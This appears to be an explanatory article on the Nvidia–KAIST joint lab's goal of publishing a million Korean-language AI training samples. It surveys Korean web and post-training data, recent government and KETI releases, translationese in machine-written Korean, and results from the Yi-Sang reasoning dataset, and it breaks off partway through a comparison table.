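# The Nvidia–KAIST plan to release Korean-language AI training data

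## What have Nvidia and KAIST said they will release?

The Nvidia-KAIST Joint AI Research Lab, a research group in Seoul, aims to create and publish at least 1 million Korean-language samples for training artificial intelligence models. A training sample is one item that a model learns from, such as a document, a dialogue or a question with its answer. The lab's head, Kim Hyun-woo (Hyunwoo Kim in Nvidia's English-language material), told reporters about the goal in Seoul on 10 November 2026. The lab is aiming for 2027, but Kim gave no more specific date.

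Nvidia is the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. It also releases its own AI models and datasets under the name Nemotron. KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a public research university founded in 1971 and based in Daejeon. The joint lab belongs to KAIST's Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI in Seoul. Nvidia announced the lab on 23 July as part of a $300 million collaboration (NVIDIA, 2026). The plans include funding at least ten KAIST researchers a year and offering each an internship at Nvidia.

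Kim came to the job from Nvidia. According to *KAIST·엔비디아, 'AI 공동연구소' 설립한다* (김, 2026), an Electronic Times report on the lab's founding, Kim was due to join the KAIST faculty in August, set the lab's research direction and oversee its joint work with Nvidia's research organisation. The November target therefore comes from the person who decides what the lab works on, though Kim described it only as a goal.

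Nearly all public information about the plan comes from one newspaper story, *Nvidia, KAIST tackle Korean AI's data shortage* (Jie, 2026), which the Korea Herald published on the day of the briefing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia-KAIST Lab Sets 2027 Goal for Korean AI Training Data* (2026) summarizes that story. Jie describes the target as the lab's first concrete research milestone since July.

### How a language model learns from text

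A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on internal numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. For example, the sentence 비 오는 날에는 파전이 생각난다 means "On rainy days, pajeon comes to mind." (Pajeon is a scallion pancake that Koreans associate with rain.) It could be divided into eight tokens: 비 / 오는 / 날 / 에는 / 파전 / 이 / 생각 / 난다. The grammatical ending 에는 roughly means "on", and 이 marks the subject. Another model's software might cut the same sentence into six tokens or twelve, so token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable.

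The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model works through a very large corpus and predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose the next token after 비 오는 날에는 ("on rainy days") is 파전 (pajeon), and the model gives it a probability of 1 percent. The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 4.6. At 50 percent, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the model learns spelling, grammar, facts and associations. It will learn to associate rain with pajeon only if the corpus contains enough text in which Koreans make that connection.

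After pretraining, a model can continue a text, but it is unreliable at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training improves this with smaller, more carefully chosen data. For example, someone could turn the rainy-day sentence into a post-training sample by writing a question about what to cook on a wet evening and an answer that recommends pajeon and gives a recipe. In the simplest kind of post-training, the model learns to predict the answer token by token, much as it did in pretraining. In other kinds, the model attempts a task and a scoring system rewards good attempts. A sample for these may contain only the task and a way to check the result.

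Developers tend to measure pretraining and post-training data in different units. In August 2026 South Korea's science ministry opened up datasets from the teams in its national programme to build AI models. *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모* (최, 2026) reported that one team, the Korean company Upstage, had assembled 1 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 500,000 items of post-training data. A figure of a million samples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage they are for.

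Early language models learned mostly from text that people wrote. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model writes. A developer instructs a generator model to write, for instance, a conversation between two office workers deciding where to eat in the rain, and saves the output. By changing the instructions slightly, the developer can generate as many conversations as it is willing to pay for. Some will be wrong or stilted, and many will resemble one another. The lab intends to produce its samples in roughly this way, and much of Kim's argument concerns the technique's weaknesses.

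### Why Kim wants to start with data

Kim told reporters that South Korea has invested heavily in AI models and computing infrastructure but has paid comparatively little attention to the data that would make those models competitive. Datasets for evaluating Korean-language models are available, but good training data is much scarcer in Korean than in English or Chinese.

Tests are a poor substitute for training material. An evaluation set only samples what a finished model knows, so a few thousand questions may be enough. Developers also have to keep those questions out of training, because otherwise the model's score partly measures memory, a problem known as contamination. So a country can have plenty of tests and still lack the material to improve the models that fail them. For example, a test question can reveal that a model doesn't connect pajeon with rain, but the model needs many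 varied pieces of ordinary Korean text to learn the connection.

Kim criticizes existing Korean training sets partly because they often rely on translation. An English article about comfort food for a rainy day, translated into correct Korean, is still likely to be about tomato soup rather than a Korean dish. Text that an AI model writes directly in Korean avoids this problem, but according to Kim it can contain unnatural expressions, and large amounts of it could make a model worse if not properly filtered.

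"Generating the data itself isn't the problem," Kim said, adding that filtering and curation take much more effort. Curation means selecting, filtering, deduplicating and balancing data before training. Jie says the lab will develop techniques for generating realistic documents from limited information, then refine the results for accuracy, diversity and duplication. An accuracy check should catch a scallion pancake recipe that omits the scallions. A diversity check covers the whole collection, because ten thousand faultless stories about the same rainy evening would teach a model little more than a few hundred would. Word-for-word duplicates are easier to deal with than a story repeated in different words.

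This account of where the work lies is believable, because generating text takes only instructions and computing time, while somebody has to decide what counts as natural Korean without an answer key. It also means that the lab may have to generate much more text than the million drafts it keeps. If nine in ten drafts failed the checks, for example, it would have to produce 10 million to keep 1 million. Kim has not given a rejection rate, so the real ratio could be very different.

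Kim also cautioned that the first million samples would not be enough to close the gap between Korean and better-supplied languages. The published accounts of the briefing contain no estimate of the size of that gap or of how many samples would close it, and no reason for choosing a million. It looks like a round number for a first instalment. Kim's own lab is about to carry out the programme Kim is arguing for, which is a reason to compare the claim of a shortage with independent figures before accepting it.

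### From Korean models to Korean data

In their July announcements, NVIDIA and KAIST described a lab with a different emphasis, and neither promised to publish data. NVIDIA called the development of models optimized for Korea, based on its own open Nemotron models, "a core focus". It also presented the lab as a centre for agentic AI, meaning systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The head of KAIST's AI graduate school also spoke of developing core agent technology specialised for the Korean language and domestic industry, 김 reported.

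By November the order of work had changed. The lab would concentrate on generating better Korean datasets and improving how existing models learn from them, rather than develop another foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses). Industry-specific datasets and agentic AI are to follow once that groundwork is in place, according to EconoTimes, which gives no dates for either.

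The July plan already involved adapting Nemotron to Korean, which requires Korean data, so the lab would have run into the shortage anyway. The bigger difference is who can use the product. A version of Nemotron that works well in Korean is useful mainly to people who want to use Nemotron, while a public dataset can be used to train any model. Kim stressed at the briefing that although Nemotron models will support the research, the datasets and training methods are for Korean AI developers more broadly. Kim described Nemotron as "just one of the trees in the forest" and ranked building up South Korea's research capacity above keeping overseas competitors away from the data.

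Nvidia can also pursue Korean-language models through Naver Cloud, a part of the Korean internet group Naver that develops the HyperCLOVA X models. On 9 November, the day before Kim's briefing, Jonathan Cohen, an Nvidia vice president for applied research, told a company conference in Seoul that Naver Cloud was combining Nemotron technology and datasets with its own Korean and corporate data. Naver Cloud also contributes pretraining and post-training data to a coalition that Nvidia set up to develop open models with outside partners, according to *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대* (권, 2026). Since a commercial partner is already building Korean models, a university lab may do more good by working on data. This is an inference from the timing, and Cohen's reported remarks did not concern the lab.

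### What the lab has not disclosed

Kim's target leaves most of the dataset undefined. The accounts of the briefing do not cover the form or length of a sample, the total number of tokens, the subjects, the generator model, the licence or the tests the lab will use to judge success.

The size of the release could vary greatly with the length of each item. A million short questions with answers, at 100 tokens each, would total 100 million tokens, while a million documents of 5,000 tokens each would total 5 billion, fifty times as many. The plan to generate "realistic documents" is only weak evidence of longer texts, because documents can also be raw material for questions and answers. In other Korean releases, the items counted vary widely. The science ministry's August release had about 35.4 million items, and 최 lists among its contents text based on video clips, spoken questions with answers,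 and multi-step reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law. Nvidia's earlier Nemotron-Personas-Korea consists of 7 million synthetic personas, which are profiles of invented people, so its count is not directly comparable to a count of long documents.

The subjects covered will determine which weaknesses the data can address. Mathematics translates fairly well because equations are the same in Korean and English, so a million Korean maths problems might improve a model's reasoning but do little about the stilted phrasing and borrowed content that Kim complained about. Everyday conversation, local government paperwork or Korean case law would address that complaint more directly, but would be harder to check because fewer of the answers are simply right or wrong.

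Nemotron's role is also unclear. A model that "supports" this kind of research might write the samples, grade them, or be the one the lab trains on the finished data to test whether the data helps. Whether Nemotron writes the samples matters most to anyone who downloads the dataset, because models trained on another model's output tend to pick up its phrasing.

"Publicly available" means only that people will be able to obtain the files. Nobody has announced the licence terms, which will determine whether a company may train a commercial product on the files or publish an altered version. EconoTimes reports that the lab has yet to settle its intellectual property terms or its industry partnerships.

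The most serious gap is the lack of any test of success. Kim's case rests on quality, but the only measurable part of the promise is the number of samples, and the lab could produce a million mediocre ones. A convincing test would be to train one copy of a model with the new samples and another with an equal amount of existing Korean data, then compare them on Korean tests that neither had seen in training. Kim may well intend something similar, given the emphasis on improving how models learn, but no such commitment appears in the published accounts. The lab has not yet released a dataset or described its method, so the best evidence of how it might proceed is the closest published research, especially Kim's own earlier projects.

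## How scarce is Korean training data, and how much would a million samples add?

A shortage of Korean training data could mean too little ordinary text for pretraining, too few questions with answers for post-training, or both. Pretraining text comes mostly from the public web, so the supply depends on how much people write in Korean and leave where a crawler can reach it. Almost all post-training data has to be created for the purpose, so there is much less of it, and a single project can noticeably increase the supply.

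### Korean text on the web

Many large pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well AI models command 30 languages, lists each language's estimated share of the archive. English has 41.06 percent, Simplified Chinese 4.99 percent and Korean 0.84 percent, so the English share is about 49 times the Korean one and the Chinese share about six times. The number of speakers explains only part of the difference. Japanese has about one and a half times as many speakers as Korean but nearly seven times the share. Czech has a larger share than Korean, 1.15 percent, with 10 million speakers to Korean's 80 million.

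Estimates put Korean at around 1 percent of the web, far behind English, but its distance from Chinese depends on the method of counting. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, a survey by an observatory of languages on the internet, puts Korean at 0.87 percent of all web pages, Chinese at 19.04 percent and English at 20.08 percent. On the million most visited sites, Korean rises to 1.62 percent and Chinese drops to 2.77 percent. The Chinese share is therefore more than twenty times the Korean one by the first count, and less than twice by the second. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean-English model, cites a figure of 0.8 percent for Korean from the survey firm W3Techs.

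The text that remains after cleaning matters more to a developer. Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing models and datasets, publishes FineWeb2, a cleaned corpus of web text in languages other than English. The paper *FineWeb2* (2025) lists 60.9 million Korean documents (213 gigabytes) and 636 million Mandarin Chinese documents (2.42 terabytes) in the corpus. By volume, that is about eleven times as much Chinese as Korean.

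Comparing Korean with English requires converting those gigabytes to tokens. Upstage found that one token holds an average of 4.69 bytes of Korean text with its own tokenizer and 3.45 bytes with that of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. At those rates, the Korean part of FineWeb2 holds between 45 billion and 62 billion tokens. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 trillion tokens in the English FineWeb, roughly 300 times as many. Part of that gap arises because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each crawl of the web, so an English page that appears in ten crawls can be counted ten times.

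The amount of text available also affects how selective a developer can be. The team behind Apertus, an open multilingual model, took much of its non-English text from FineWeb2. For 20 languages, it kept only the best tenth or the best third of the documents, according to *Apertus* (2025). Korean was not one of the 20, so the team sampled Korean documents at random. The number of documents alone can't explain why Korean was left out, because Standard Arabic was included with slightly fewer.

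Burkert and colleagues found that a model's translation quality closely follows the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86, so each doubling of the share goes with about the same gain in quality. They still put Korean in their best-supplied group of ten languages, because every major AI lab trains and tests its models specifically on Korean. The leading commercial models therefore probably handle Korean better than its 0.84 percent share suggests. The shortage most affects developers who have only public data.

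Those developers also face a legal problem. Anyone can download FineWeb2, but its text comes from millions of websites whose owners never agreed to its use. *KORMo* (2025), a report on another open Korean-English model, describes Korean pretraining data with permissive licences as "extremely scarce". To make up for the shortage, the KORMo team generated five Korean datasets from English material.

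Two smaller collections show that an open Korean dataset does not need to be very large to stand out. *Open Korean Historical Corpus*, by Song, Kim and colleagues, offers 5.1 billion openly licensed tokens, but its texts span 1,300 years and six languages, so only part of it resembles the Korean that people write today. In January 2026 the education company Elice Group announced a Korean translation of an English corpus of educational web pages. The full translation has about 190 billion tokens, at least three times the Korean part of FineWeb2, but Elice released only 5 percent of it, about 9.5 billion tokens. Financial News still ranked that sample among the largest high-quality open Korean datasets in *Elice Group Releases Korean AI Training Datasets on Hugging Face* (2026).

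For pretraining, Kim Hyun-woo's claim of a Korean data shortage holds up well in comparison with English and less precisely in comparison with Chinese. Upstage trained Solar Open on about 19.7 trillion tokens, and the whole Korean part of FineWeb2 would have covered at most 0.3 percent of that. The company generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data for the model, partly to make up for the lack of Korean.

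### Questions and answers for post-training

*GLAN-QnA-KR* (2026) has the most recent list of open Korean post-training data. Its author, Daekeun Kim, is an independent researcher, not the lab's head. The paper presents a new instruction set (a collection of questions or commands with answers) and compares it with others on Hugging Face. Daekeun Kim checked the sizes and licences on 12 May 2026.

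| Dataset | Samples | Origin | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAN-QnA-KR | 303,581 | Written in Korean by a Microsoft model | OpenRAIL (allows commercial use, bans harmful uses) |
| KoCommercial | 175,454 | Combined from existing Korean sets | MIT |
| KULLM-v2 | 152,630 | Translated from English | Apache 2.0 |
| KOR-OpenOrca-Platypus-v3 | 34,214 | Translated from English | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) |
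| KOpen-platypus | 24,926 | Translated from English | CC BY 4.0 |
| KoAlpaca-v1.1a | 21,155 | Korean questions from a Q&A site, plus items modelled on an English set | Not stated |
| ko-code-alpaca-QA | 9,700 | Korean programming questions | Apache 2.0 |

The seven sets add up to 721,660 samples, so the joint lab's million would be larger than all of them together. The number of distinct samples is lower because KoCommercial includes KoAlpaca. KoAlpaca has no stated licence, so KoCommercial's permissive MIT licence may not give anyone the right to use that part of the data. About 212,000 of the samples are translations. All seven sets date from 2023 or 2024, which is old for AI-written text because the models have improved so much since then.

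The largest set is in Korean but contains little about Korean history, law or literature. Daekeun Kim generated it from a list of academic disciplines that Microsoft researchers had drawn up, and acknowledges that the list leans towards Western universities. The discipline with the most samples is grant writing and fundraising.

### The missing 5.79 million prompts

Only three of these sets exceed 100,000 rows. Daekeun Kim states that no other Korean instruction set does, but Son, Yang and colleagues had already presented a much larger one, Yi-Sang, in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025). Yi-Sang has 5.79 million prompts and 3.7 million reasoning traces, which are answers in which a model writes out its working before it reaches a conclusion. The researchers called it the largest publicly documented post-training resource for Korean.

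The two papers can't both be right about the whole field. Daekeun Kim's table omits the data from Son and colleagues, even though it covers Hugging Face, where they direct readers to find it. The table covers only that site and lists nothing newer than 2024, so the survey probably missed later releases, even though Daekeun Kim rechecked the listed sets in 2026. The table also lacks an instruction set that the KORMo team put on Hugging Face. That set is clearly big enough to qualify, since Upstage drew 10,000 Korean answers with reasoning and 10,000 without from it to test its own software. Daekeun Kim may have regarded reasoning data as a separate category, but the paper contains no such rule.

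A second reason for the conflict is that Son and colleagues collected 5.79 million prompts but cannot share all of them. They gathered questions from Korean Q&A sites and online communities, starting from a list of 54 and skipping those that prohibit crawling. Other sites permit crawling but forbid commercial use and redistribution, so the researchers trained on questions from those sites without republishing them. They do not report how many of the 5.79 million prompts they withheld for this reason.

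Yi-Sang also contains less Korean than its size suggests. Son and colleagues had the generator model reason mostly in English while keeping key terms in Korean, and they kept only traces in which Korean made up 5 to 20 percent of the characters. This mix helps when the aim is better reasoning, but as a source of natural Korean, Yi-Sang is useful mainly for its questions, which ordinary people wrote.

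Son and colleagues cut the collection to 260,000 samples for their final training runs. About 62,000 of these are translations from OpenThoughts, an English reasoning dataset that they say has nearly a million competition-style problems. OpenThoughts alone therefore has about as many competition-style problems as the joint lab has promised samples in total.

Korean post-training data is also scarce, though Daekeun Kim's table overstates the shortage. Developers can find large sets of Korean questions, but large sets that are recent, written in Korean throughout and clearly licensed are much harder to find.

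### What the government released in August 2026

The biggest recent addition came on 27 August 2026, when the science ministry released 29 datasets on AI Hub, the government's website for sharing AI training data. They contain about 35.44 million items, or roughly 1.56 trillion tokens, according to a ZDNet Korea report (김, 2026, *'독파모' 학습데이터 29종 푼다…1.56조 토큰 'AI허브' 개방*). Five teams in the national AI model programme built the data: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research.

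Taken at face value, this would end any shortage. It is about 25 times the Korean text in FineWeb2, even on the higher estimate. The contents are less helpful to someone who wants Korean prose, because most of the items come from video or audio:

| Team | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | 2.34 million public videos, 520,000 broadcast videos, 15.5 million texts based on video clips, 12 million spoken questions with answers |
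| Upstage | 1 trillion tokens of pretraining data, 500,000 post-training samples |
| SK Telecom | Multi-step reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law; post-training data based on speech and images; about 10,000 prompts for safety testing |
| NC AI | Seven datasets, drawn from sources such as manufacturing documents and recorded calls to complaint lines |
| LG AI Research | More than 170,000 video clips of household chores, filmed in 50 Korean homes |

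Naver Cloud's four categories come to 30.36 million items, or 86 percent of the total. Videos and spoken questions make up at least 15 million items, about 42 percent of the release. The share must be higher, because SK Telecom and NC AI also supplied audio in quantities that the reports don't give. Another 44 percent is Naver's texts about video clips, such as captions that describe a scene sentence by sentence. A caption could teach a model to recognise somebody frying pajeon, but it wouldn't explain why people make it when it rains.

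Upstage's trillion tokens make up 64 percent of the token count but at most a small part of the items, because fewer than 5 million items remain after subtracting Naver's and LG's. Even if all of those were Upstage's pretraining data, each would average more than 200,000 tokens, the length of a very long novel. An item in that dataset is probably a file that bundles many documents, so the total of 35.44 million items is a poor measure of the amount of text.

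The reports also don't give the Korean share of Upstage's trillion tokens. If all of them were Korean, Upstage would have released at least 16 times as much Korean text as FineWeb2's developers found on the web. It seems more likely that the trillion includes a lot of English or synthetic text, since Upstage used both heavily for Solar Open.

According to ZDNet Korea's 김, the release is in theory big enough to train a model with 70 to 80 billion parameters. That is about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb for using a fixed computing budget efficiently. Developers now routinely train on far more data. Solar Open, for example, has 102 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus more than 12 times the size of the release.

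The release makes a clearer difference for post-training. Upstage's set of 500,000 samples is larger than any in Daekeun Kim's table, and it is meant for AI agents that reason, make decisions and carry out tasks. SK Telecom's safety prompts reflect Korean law and widely shared Korean values, which a translated set would be unlikely to cover.

김 reports that the data is free to Korean companies, researchers, students and other citizens, while Financial News' *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026) describes the eligible group as anyone in South Korea. Neither report mentions access for developers abroad. Some of the data is available only inside a "safe zone", a secure online workspace that requires a separate application. Developers can't simply copy those files and train a model elsewhere.

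Two public bodies checked the data for quality, personal information and harmful content, and the ministry left out anything with licensing restrictions. Each team had to release at least half of the data it had built with public money. Four teams released everything that passed the checks, while LG released a selection large enough to meet the requirement. The ministry plans to add data from the programme's second stage.

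### KETI's four datasets

On 3 November, a week before Kim Hyun-woo's briefing, the Korea Electronics Technology Institute (KETI), a public research institute, released four more datasets. *KETI, 한국어 AI 키우고 진단하는 데이터셋 4종 공개* (주, 2026) describes their contents.

Only one of the four, K-MIND, is mainly for building models. It has about 115.6 hours of one-to-one conversation between 286 speakers, recorded face to face on video. It captures tone of voice, speaking speed, facial expressions and gaze along with the words. At an ordinary pace of speech, a transcript would probably come to only one or two million tokens, less than one thousandth of the Korean text in FineWeb2. But the web contains very little material like this, and a generator model can't supply real people's pauses and glances.

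The other three datasets are tests, which fits Kim Hyun-woo's remark that Korean has a better supply of tests than of training data. KoMMERCE has 15,293 fashion-shopping consultations and measures, among other things, whether a model remembers what a customer asked for. K-Prism has 1,002 questions that test whether a model invents facts when it works with text and images together. KoEVD pairs 13,552 harmful or sensitive Korean utterances with 71,395 possible responses to test whether a model picks a safe one. KETI has put all four datasets on AI Hub and Hugging Face.

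### The size of a million samples

Existing Korean datasets suggest realistic lengths for the lab's samples, which Kim Hyun-woo has not specified.

The first is an ordinary question with an answer. In GLAN-QnA-KR, the median question has 313 characters and the median answer 1,098, for a total of 1,411. In the usual computer encoding, a Korean syllable takes three bytes, while a space, a digit or a Latin letter takes one. If three quarters of the characters are Korean syllables, the total is about 3,500 bytes. At Upstage's rate of 4.69 bytes per token, that is about 750 tokens, or about 1,000 at the gpt-oss rate. A few very long answers pull the averages above the medians, but using averages raises the estimate by only 8 percent. The average Korean document in FineWeb2 is also 3,500 bytes, so the same estimate applies to a million short documents.

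Reasoning traces are longer. Yi-Sang has 6.77 billion tokens across 3.7 million traces, an average of about 1,800 tokens each. Son and colleagues excluded traces longer than 16,000 tokens from their final selection because very long ones slowed down training. A million samples that all reached this limit would be an extreme case.

| Assumed length | Tokens per sample | Tokens in a million samples | Compared with Korean text in FineWeb2 | Compared with Solar Open's training corpus |
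|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAN-QnA-KR's median question and answer | 750 | 0.75 billion | 1.7% | 0.004% |
| Yi-Sang's average reasoning trace | 1,800 | 1.8 billion | 4% | 0.009% |
| Longest trace in Yi-Sang's final selection | 16,000 | 16 billion | 35% | 0.08% |

The comparison with FineWeb2 uses the lower estimate of 45 billion tokens, which is based on Upstage's rate. Yi-Sang's token counts come from different software, so the figures in its rows are more approximate.

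A million samples would add very little to a model's pretraining data. Upstage planned to train Solar Open on 20 trillion tokens in three months, or about 150 million a minute. At that speed, a million samples as long as those in GLAN-QnA-KR would take about five minutes to process. A million average reasoning traces would take 12 minutes, and even the extreme case would take less than two hours.

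Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality correlates with a logarithmic measure of training data. On that measure, 0.75 billion extra tokens would cover about 0.4 percent of the distance between Korean and English, and 16 billion would cover about 8 percent. A pattern across 30 languages can't predict what new data will do for one of them, and the lab intends its samples to be better than the average web page. A developer could also repeat the samples several times or save them for the end of pretraining, as Upstage did with its best material. Those choices would increase the samples' effect, but a billion tokens still couldn't replace the missing trillions. Kim Hyun-woo himself cautioned that the first million samples would not close the gap.

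For post-training, however, a million samples would be a lot. It would be more than three times as many as GLAN-QnA-KR contains, twice as many as Upstage put on AI Hub and nearly four times as many as Son and colleagues used in their final training runs. Those 260,000 samples were enough to train nine models with between 4 billion and 35 billion parameters. The team had 3.7 million traces available, but its budget was too small to train on all of them several times. A university group or small company with a similar budget might not have the computing power to use the lab's whole release either.

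A small quantity has more effect here because the samples mainly teach the model to use what it learned in pretraining. They teach new facts more slowly, so a million well-written conversations could still leave a gap in the model's knowledge of Korea.

How much a million samples would add also depends on how widely the lab spreads them. GLAN-QnA-KR has an average of 280 samples for each of its 1,084 disciplines. A million samples spread over the same disciplines would provide about 920 for each. If the lab chose 50 subjects that existing datasets neglect, such as Korean tenancy law or regional cooking, each could have 20,000 samples, almost as many as all of KoAlpaca.

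## What goes wrong with translated and machine-written Korean?

Kim Hyun-woo complains that much of the existing Korean training data comes from English, and that Korean written directly by an AI model can sound unnatural. The unnatural wording and foreign frame of reference that translation leaves in a text is called translationese. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) traces the term to the linguist Martin Gellerstam, who introduced it in 1986. Human translators produce translationese too. Simple software can reliably tell translated text from original text, and does so better than professional translators, partly because it picks up on small grammatical words.

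### Translationese in three sentences

A Korean speaker might say 비 오는 날에는 파전이 생각난다 ("On rainy days, pajeon comes to mind"). An English speaker would more likely say "Rainy days make me think of pajeon," which translates literally as 비 오는 날은 나로 하여금 파전을 생각하게 만든다. That sentence is grammatical, but it copies an English construction in which the weather makes the speaker do something, and it includes a "me" that a Korean speaker would leave out. Linguists call this kind of copy a calque.

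Another kind of mistake involves speech levels, the Korean verb endings that show how the speaker stands in relation to the listener. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation*, which describes a 2026 project on banking chatbots, lists six levels, two of which are falling out of use. English verbs don't show this relationship, so a translator has to guess. Suppose someone texts a friend, "Hey, it's raining. Want to get pajeon?" A bad guess would be 야, 비 온다. 파전 먹으러 가시겠습니까? 야 is a "hey" for close friends, while 가시겠습니까 is how a hotel receptionist might address a guest. A friend would write 갈래?

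The third sentence is worded correctly. 대통령이 대법관을 지명하면 상원이 인준한다 means "The president nominates Supreme Court justices, and the Senate confirms them." This is true of the United States, but South Korea's parliament has only one chamber, so there is no Senate. An American writer doesn't need to name the country, and a faithful translation won't name it either. A model trained on the Korean version could learn something false about Korea.

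The two pajeon sentences contain language errors, which an editor could correct without special knowledge. The Senate sentence contains a content error, so somebody has to replace the facts. Some material needs a complete redesign. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which presents Korean tests for speech models, includes rules for adapting an English exercise on the order of adjectives. Korean has no equivalent rule, so the developers replaced the exercise with questions about Korean grammar. One asks whether "three students came" should be 세 명의 학생이 왔다 or 삼 명의 학생이 왔다. Korean has two sets of numerals, and only the first sentence uses the right one.

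In *KMMLU*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) assessed language and content separately. They took 570 questions that GPT-4 had translated from MMLU, an American multiple-choice test, and 450 questions from Korean exams. Two of the researchers judged how natural each question sounded and whether it required knowledge of Korea. The Korean questions sounded much more natural, and about a fifth of the Korean test required knowledge of Korean culture, society or law. Some of the translated questions assumed familiarity with American government or slang. Translation software has improved since GPT-4 and should make fewer language errors, but better translation won't remove a question's American content, such as a reference to the Senate.

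How much the content matters depends on the subject. *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on translated questions with their scores on Korean professional licensing exams. The gap was small in medicine and much larger in law, where the translated questions follow US standards. Differences in difficulty between the exams could explain part of this. The pharmacists' exam is a clearer example. Several models scored above 85 percent on it but failed because they did not reach the minimum score on the law section.

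### Korean that a model writes directly

A developer can have a model write directly in Korean instead of translating, but the text may still contain translationese. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) tested smaller language models on pairs of Swedish sentences, one idiomatic and one typical of translation. The models often preferred the translationese, even when they weren't given the English original.

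Machine-written Korean also has habits of its own. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, show how GPT-4o revised a sentence that means roughly "But we have no way of knowing each other's feelings":

| Writer | Korean |
|---|---|
| Person | 근데 서로 마음을 알 길이 없어요 |
| GPT-4o | 그러나 마음을 알 수 없습니다 |

GPT-4o replaced the conversational "but" (근데) with the bookish "however" (그러나) and the everyday polite ending with a formal one. It dropped the word for "each other" and turned the idiom "there is no road to knowing" into "cannot know". The new sentence is correct, in a register that suits a news bulletin.

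According to Kim and Lee, language models often reduce Korean's speech levels to a single formal style. They also tend to repeat sentence endings, write sentences of similar length and choose generic word combinations. The researchers built a detector from 47 such features and tested it on text from five models. Given one human text and one machine-written text, it picks out the machine-written one about 88 percent of the time on average. The figure is 99.6 percent for newspaper editorials but only 74 percent for research abstracts, probably because people already write abstracts to a formula.

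A formal style is acceptable in an editorial, but it becomes a fault when a million samples share it, because a model trained on them would have little chance to learn how friends or colleagues talk. Text can also pass a detector because of features nobody would want to reproduce, such as human spelling mistakes, so a sample that passes is not necessarily better.

Asking a model for a particular speech level helps only partly. In *LoCar*, a study by KAIST and BMW, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) instructed 11 models, six of them from Korean developers, to answer drivers' questions at one of three levels. The models were generally polite but often confused everyday politeness (haeyo) with formal politeness (hapsyo). AI models that graded the answers made the same mistake, and agreed with human judgments of speech level only 69 percent of the time. Adding a simple program that checks the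 ending of each sentence raised agreement to 94 percent. A dataset developer could therefore catch many of these errors with a similar program, as long as each sample is labeled with its intended level.

### Yi-Sang's 5.79 million questions

Researchers can also collect natural Korean from people. Son and colleagues did this for Yi-Sang, the large post-training collection that they could republish only in part. They sorted the 54 candidate websites by legal status and dropped 26, including all that prohibited crawling and others that were too small, too hard to process or nearly identical to another site.

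The remaining sites yielded 5.79 million prompts, which the team kept word for word. Developers often use a model to tidy up questions from the web, but the team found that this removes typos, abbreviations and internet slang, and that a model trained on the tidied questions responds less well to real users. The team discarded only prompts that were very short or very long, or that had too little Korean.

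The answers in Yi-Sang, by contrast, come from a machine. The researchers considered answers from the web unreliable, so they had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answer from scratch. After filtering, they had 3.7 million reasoning traces. Trial runs on different kinds of question then helped them choose the final 260,000 examples. These include 86,000 on programming, 66,000 from exams, 62,000 translated problems and 37,000 on science. (The four figures add up to only 251,000, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

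The team used this subset to train nine existing models and named the resulting models KO-REAson. Across nine tests, their scores rose by an average of 18.6 points. The largest KO-REAson model averaged 64.0, ahead of four well-known reasoning models of roughly similar size, the best of which scored 59.6.

The average conceals large differences. Before training, two of the nine models scored below 25 percent on a four-choice test, which is worse than guessing. The test software counted an answer as wrong if it wasn't in the required format, so these two probably gained a lot just from learning the format. The following averages, calculated from the study's results, show the gains with and without them:

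| Tests | Average gain, all nine models | Average gain without those two |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (three tests) | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| General and professional knowledge (three tests) | 18.7 | 13.4 |
| Korean language and culture (three tests) | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| All nine tests | 18.6 | 14.1 |

The training therefore improved mathematics far more than knowledge of Korean. SK Telecom's A.X-3.1, the largest of the nine and the strongest in Korean at the start, got worse on two of the Korean tests. Its score fell from 84.0 to 78.9 on HAE-RAE Bench, which covers vocabulary, reading and history, and from 76.6 to 70.9 on CLIcK, a test of general knowledge about Korea. The paper's text mentions only two declines, both of less than two points, but its table shows these larger ones.

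### Reasoning in English, Korean or a mixture

Yi-Sang's reasoning traces are mostly in English with key terms in Korean. Son and colleagues chose this mixture after comparing it with the alternatives on two base models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Kanana-1.5-8B from the Korean company Kakao. They trained three versions of each model, which differed in the language of their reasoning.

| Base model | Reasoning language | HAE-RAE Bench (Korean language and culture) | MCLM (translated competition maths) | KMMLU-Redux (Korean technical exams) |
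|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | English | 50.3 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Korean | 40.6 | 25.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mixed | 54.9 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | English | 66.2 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
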